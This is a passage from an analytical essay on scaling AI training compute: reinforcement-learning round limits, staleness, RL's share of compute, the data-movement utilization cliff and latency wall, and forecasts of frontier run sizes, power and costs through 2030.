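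Staleness also varies between attempts in the same batch. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the model is writing from those made while a finished attempt waits for training. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but a long attempt will still span several updates. A fixed age limit would therefore tend to discard the longest attempts. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead limits updates more tightly for the tokens with the largest mismatch and treats the rest normally. Cursor's generating chips load new weights mid-attempt, so the later tokens are less stale.

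### How many rounds fit into a run

In strictly sequential RL, the next round can't start until the longest attempt has finished and the weights have changed. Therefore

rounds ≤ run time / (tokens in the longest attempt / generation speed + other delays)

where the other delays include scoring, training and sending the weights. An attempt of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With no other delays, 100 days allow 8,640 rounds.

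This length is realistic for coding work, where attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The number of rounds matters because Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL that kept improving a model over many thousands of steps.

Asynchronous training raises the number of gradient steps. If an attempt takes time T and the method tolerates attempts k steps old, the developer can make k updates while the model writes one attempt:

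gradient steps ≈ k × run time / T

The table assumes a k of 16, the staleness at which *GAC* matched synchronous training, and one gradient step per round in the sequential case.

| Attempt | Duration | Sequential steps in 100 days | Steps with attempts 16 steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens at 100 per second | 1.7 minutes | 86,400 | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 tokens at 100 per second | 17 minutes | 8,640 | 138,000 |
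| 100,000 tokens at 460 per second | 3.6 minutes | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| Task lasting 8 hours | 8 hours | 300 | 4,800 |
| Task lasting a week | 7 days | 14 | 230 |

The last column is optimistic for uncorrected GRPO. If 16 times the staleness requires a sixteenth of the learning rate, the developer takes 16 times as many steps, but each moves the weights about a sixteenth as far, so the total movement is no greater than before. Overlap would still keep the chips busy, but it wouldn't speed up learning. A correction that works at the original learning rate would avoid this loss.

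Faster generation helps in direct proportion, but the delays that cause the latency wall eventually limit it too. The model must run each token through every layer before starting the next. In Epoch AI's November 2024 example, a forward pass takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, half as long as the shortest pretraining step, which gives the 460 tokens per second in the table. The 100,000 passes needed for one attempt would take about 50,000 times as long as that pretraining step.

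Speculative decoding can exceed that speed by having a lightweight predictor draft several tokens, which the full model then checks together in one pass. Cursor trained extra layers for speculative decoding so that it could serve Composer 2 to users faster. Cursor also penalizes long attempts during RL, and the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel, which shortens the chain of sequential steps.

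None of this helps much when the delay comes from the task. A model that has to wait hours for a program or an experiment to finish can't save that time by writing faster. Developers could score such tasks partway through, or train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Otherwise, an eight-hour task allows only 300 sequential rounds in 100 days.

### More attempts per update

A developer with spare chips can generate more attempts in each round. SemiAnalysis reports that developers use anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts per question, and that there is no technical limit. More attempts make the gradient less noisy, but with diminishing returns, as with larger batches in pretraining. There seems to be no public estimate of the critical batch size for frontier RL.

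RL alone would need a very large batch to reach the utilization cliff at 2e28 FLOP. The model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design uses 4 trillion parameters per token. Assuming 8 FLOP per parameter to generate and train on each token, 8,640 sequential rounds would use 1.1e26 FLOP with INTELLECT-2's 4,096 attempts per round and 100,000 tokens per attempt. Reaching the cliff would take about 720,000 attempts per round.

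At 16 attempts per question, that is 45,000 questions per round and about 390 million over the run. INTELLECT-2 had 285,000 tasks, and Cursor never trains on the same task twice. Making more attempts per question or discarding many attempts before training would reduce the number of tasks needed, but a developer might still run out of good tasks before running out of chips.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

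Leading laboratories rarely publish how they split compute between pretraining and RL, and the available figures measure different things. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 17 percent of all GPU-hours to RL, a count that includes experiments and failed runs but not synthetic data generation. In the final runs, the stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which include some preference training as well as RL, took about 8 percent of its GPU-hours.

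Commercial developers seem to have gone further. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That figure doesn't show what share of Grok 4's total compute went to RL. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute went to "additional training and RL" on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This probably includes further pretraining on code, which Cursor used for Composer 2, so RL's own share is probably lower. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in capability to growing RL compute.

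Devoting more compute to RL isn't always best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best RL share for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 percent as the compute budget grew. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share, and the best RL share rises with the budget, then falls. Neither result comes from anything near a frontier model. Scaling up training after pretraining also takes a lot of testing and high-quality data, according to Epoch AI, which warns that public data on how RL scales are thin.

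RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, if RL took half of a model's chip time, it would account for only a third of the FLOP.

### What counts as one training run

A model's total training compute can exceed the pretraining ceilings even if no single run does. If a developer used 2e28 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for RL, the total would be 4e28 FLOP, but the RL half would go largely to generating attempts on chips that don't need to exchange gradients. Comparing the total with the utilization cliff would wrongly suggest that the developer had passed it.

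Some totals also combine runs by different organizations, as with Composer 2.5, where Moonshot did the original pretraining. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then consolidated them into a single model. The specialists could be trained in parallel, so the final model can have more RL steps behind it than would fit into one sequence.

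Pretraining and RL compete for time when one has to follow the other. The pretraining ceilings grow with the square of the run time, so a developer who uses one of three months for RL reduces them to 44 percent of their three-month values.

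## What the ceilings imply for forecasts of frontier compute (2024 to December 2026)

In August 2024, three months before its article on data movement, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would very likely be possible by 2030. The later article places the utilization cliff at 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of that size. The forecast can still hold, because a developer can go past the cliff by paying more per useful FLOP, and because longer runs and newer chips raise the cliff to about 2e29 FLOP. Limits on electricity and money look likely to stop growth well before latency does.

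### Four constraints on a run in 2030

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would exceed GPT-4's compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the latency wall and the power, chips and data a developer could obtain by then, assuming that runs would last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
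|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30–1e32 |

Power is the tightest constraint. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as power-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, from about 135 gigawatts to about 6 gigawatts.

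Epoch AI's central estimate is that one developer could get 8 GW for a single training run by 2030. It expected US data center capacity to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by then, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80 percent of its share into one run.

Chips are the next limit, with a best guess of 100 million H100 equivalents available for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. Data could also become scarce, since a dense run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, twice the low end of the estimated supply. The latency range starts 15 times above the forecast, so latency does not affect it.

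Epoch AI forecast only what is technically feasible, not whether developers will be willing to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to build on this scale.

### What passing the cliff would cost

None of the four constraints covers the data movement that leaves chips idle inside a cluster. A rough estimate of what this omission is worth follows from two of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results: the number of chips that can work efficiently grows only as the square root of training compute, and beyond it utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. For runs past the cliff, this gives

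chips needed ∝ compute^(5/4) with the cube root

chips needed ∝ compute^(7/6) with the fourth root

A three-month run of 2e29 FLOP on H100s would therefore use ten times the compute of a run at the cliff but need 15 to 18 times as many chips, so each useful FLOP would cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. A developer whose chip capacity grows fivefold a year would make up the difference in three or four months. Training compute would also grow more slowly past the cliff, because five times as many chips would do only 3.6 to 4 times as much training. These ratios hold until latency becomes the bottleneck.

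Much of the gap between the two results comes from their different assumptions. The cliff at 2e28 FLOP is for a three-month run, and it rises with the square of the run time. A nine-month run, the longest that the August forecast allows, would have its cliff at 1.8e29 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed a longer run, of over 300 days, when it calculated that a 5 GW campus could reach 2e29 FLOP. Newer hardware also raises the cliff. The formula puts it at about 3e29 FLOP for a three-month run on racks of 72 GB200 GPUs.

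### The claim that the cliff was three years away

In November 2024, Epoch AI wrote that developers would reach 2e28 FLOP in around three years. It started from a largest known run of about 5e25 FLOP and a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year. The time to reach a target is

years = log(target / starting compute) / log(yearly growth)

The target is 400 times the starting compute, which takes 3.7 years to reach at fivefold growth a year and 4.3 years at fourfold. Counting from the article's publication, compute would reach the target between August 2028 and March 2029.

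The three-year estimate is consistent with the rounded figures in the technical paper. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the cliff at about 1e28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run, and at 4.2-fold growth a year, training compute would reach that level in 3.2 years. They also wrote that the latency barrier, at about 1e31 FLOP, was about seven years away. At their growth rate, it would take eight years using the rounded figures (1e26 to 1e31 FLOP) and nine years using 5e25 to 2e31.

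The claim about the cliff holds up better if growth is counted from the record model's announcement. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which used about 5e25 FLOP, in December 2023. Growth of four to five times a year from that date reaches 2e28 FLOP between August 2027 and April 2028, close to three years after the article.

### The largest known run

The next big step in training compute was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5e26 FLOP, ten times as much as Gemini Ultra 19 months earlier. That is growth of about 4.3-fold a year, in line with the trend.

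Grok 4 was still the largest known run when Epoch AI summarized its findings in 2026. If fivefold growth had continued, the record would have reached about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. Some developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute, so the known record is a lower bound on the largest run.

AI companies also had reasons to hold back from larger pretraining runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4's results were also discouraging. It was pretrained on more data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

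### What the largest sites could train

Data centers have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 megawatts but has more computing capacity. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

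Epoch AI's 10 GW design provides a way to convert power into training compute. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs draws 132 kilowatts, and other computing equipment adds 10 percent. Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6e17 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI supplies these inputs but not the following result, which treats Colossus 2 as if it contained only such racks:

racks = 946 megawatts / 145 kilowatts ≈ 6,500

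peak speed = 6,500 × 3.6e17 ≈ 2.3e21 FLOP per second

compute in 100 days = 2.3e21 × 30% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6e27 FLOP

A second estimate gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI put Colossus 2's capacity from July 2026 at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which would do 5.7e27 FLOP in 100 days at the same utilization. A later version of its data raises the site's capacity to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 8e27 FLOP.

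| Ceiling | FLOP | Share that Colossus 2 could reach in 100 days, at 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization cliff, H100s | 2e28 | 30% |
| Utilization cliff, 72-GPU GB200 racks | 3e29 | 2% |
| Utilization cliff, H100s, faster batch growth | 3e30 | 0.2% |
| Latency wall | 2e31 | 0.03% |

A run that filled Colossus 2 for 100 days should lose little time to data movement. It looks close to the scale at which training on H100s becomes much less efficient, but the second row is a better comparison for a site with newer GPUs.

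A developer probably wouldn't use the whole site for one run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as the site's users, and developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and divided its compute that year about evenly between research and serving customers. A training run using the whole research half for 100 days could have reached about 4.5e27 FLOP, but OpenAI would have had to stop all other research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

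Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. It expects Meta's Hyperion to hold the record in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. At 30 percent utilization, that capacity would perform 1.9e28 FLOP in 100 days, so a single site could complete a run at the original cliff by about April 2028.

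### Dates, money and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives an estimate of fivefold growth a year in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. The low end of its 90 percent interval is fourfold growth a year.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, the slowest of these rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same rate for the leading machines, whose performance doubled every nine months. Frontier developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of the supply, their growth would depend on total chip production. If runs also stop getting longer around 2027, as Epoch AI has suggested, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold.

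The dates in the table start from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025. The rental costs assume H100s at $3.50 an hour running at full 16-bit speed. Power and construction costs are scaled up from Epoch AI's 10 GW design, which performs 4.8e28 FLOP in 100 days and whose racks and buildings cost about $240 billion.

| Run (FLOP) | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | H100 rental, 2024 prices | Power, GB200 racks | Cost to build, GB200 racks |
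|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e28 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | $20 billion | 4 GW | $100 billion |
| 2e29 | Early 2029 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | $200 billion | 42 GW | $1 trillion |
| 3e30 | Late 2030 | Late 2031 | Early 2035 | $3 trillion | 630 GW | $15 trillion |
| 2e31 | Early 2032 | Early 2033 | Early 2037 | $20 trillion | 4,200 GW | $100 trillion |

If no developer had exceeded 5e26 FLOP by December 2026, and growth resumed only then, every date would be about 17 months later.

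Building costs more than renting because the owner pays for equipment that will work for years after the run. The table's building costs may be too low for other kinds of chips. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion when it had the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that price per H100-equivalent, enough capacity to perform 2e28 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $190 billion, nearly twice the figure in the table.

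Better chips would reduce both the power and the money needed. In August 2024, Epoch AI measured a 1.28-fold yearly improvement in performance per watt, and it now gives 1.49-fold for performance per dollar. If both trends continue and compute grows fivefold a year, a run at the original cliff of 2e28 FLOP in late 2027 would need about 2.6 GW and $50 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend that much on compute in 2026, so a single company could afford such a run.

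The next ceiling would be much harder to reach. With the same improvements, a run of 3e30 FLOP in late 2030 would need about 180 GW and $2.8 trillion. All US power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, and the August 2024 forecast put the most one developer could get at 45 GW. Epoch AI reports that global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so this one cluster would cost nearly three years of that spending.

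A run at the latency wall in early 2032 would need about 890 GW of power and cost about $13 trillion. Actual requirements would be far higher, because those figures still assume 30 percent utilization.

Companies have so far been able to finance the growth of frontier compute, and an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. But another analysis listed there, from June 2026, projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud and internet companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

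### How other forecasts treat data movement

Forecasters of compute usually add up chips, power or money and assume that developers can use the chips together efficiently. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 to accompany its AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. It derives this growth from better chips and higher production. It measures training compute by the chips' processing performance, which doesn't account for the links between them.

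Including a data-movement limit would barely change what such a stock could train. If one developer used a tenth of it for 100 days at 30 percent utilization, the run would total 5e28 FLOP. A run of that size is past the cliff on H100s, but this would raise the cost per FLOP by about a quarter at most. On 72-GPU GB200 racks, it is well below the cliff. Even all 100 million H100 equivalents would do only 5e29 FLOP in that time, a fortieth of the latency wall.

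Some forecasts concern runs too small for the limit to matter. Epoch AI extrapolated current trends to predict that about 30 notable models will exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. That threshold is 1/200 of the H100 cliff, so developers could train all of these models without coming near the cliff.

Epoch AI's 2025 article on distributed training counts data movement between sites but not within them. Including movement within sites wouldn't change the article's conclusion that power shortages are unlikely to slow AI's growth much, because a run of 5e28 FLOP is well below the cliff for GB200 racks.

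A limit would make more difference to forecasts that extend the fivefold trend to the end of the decade. Epoch AI writes that current trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030." Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would produce a run of 3.4e30 FLOP at the end of 2030, about 17 times the August 2024 forecast. If developers passed the GB200 cliff at 3e29 FLOP in mid-2029 and kept adding chips at the same pace, falling utilization would reduce that figure to between 2.1e30 and 2.4e30. If utilization started falling at the H100 cliff instead, the figure would be between 1.2e30 and 1.6e30.

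The developer therefore loses between a third and two thirds of the compute, which is equivalent to a delay of three to eight months if compute grows fivefold a year. The power supply would lower the same forecast much more. With 45 GW and chips that had improved at the usual rate, a developer could do only about 8e29 FLOP in 100 days at the end of 2030.
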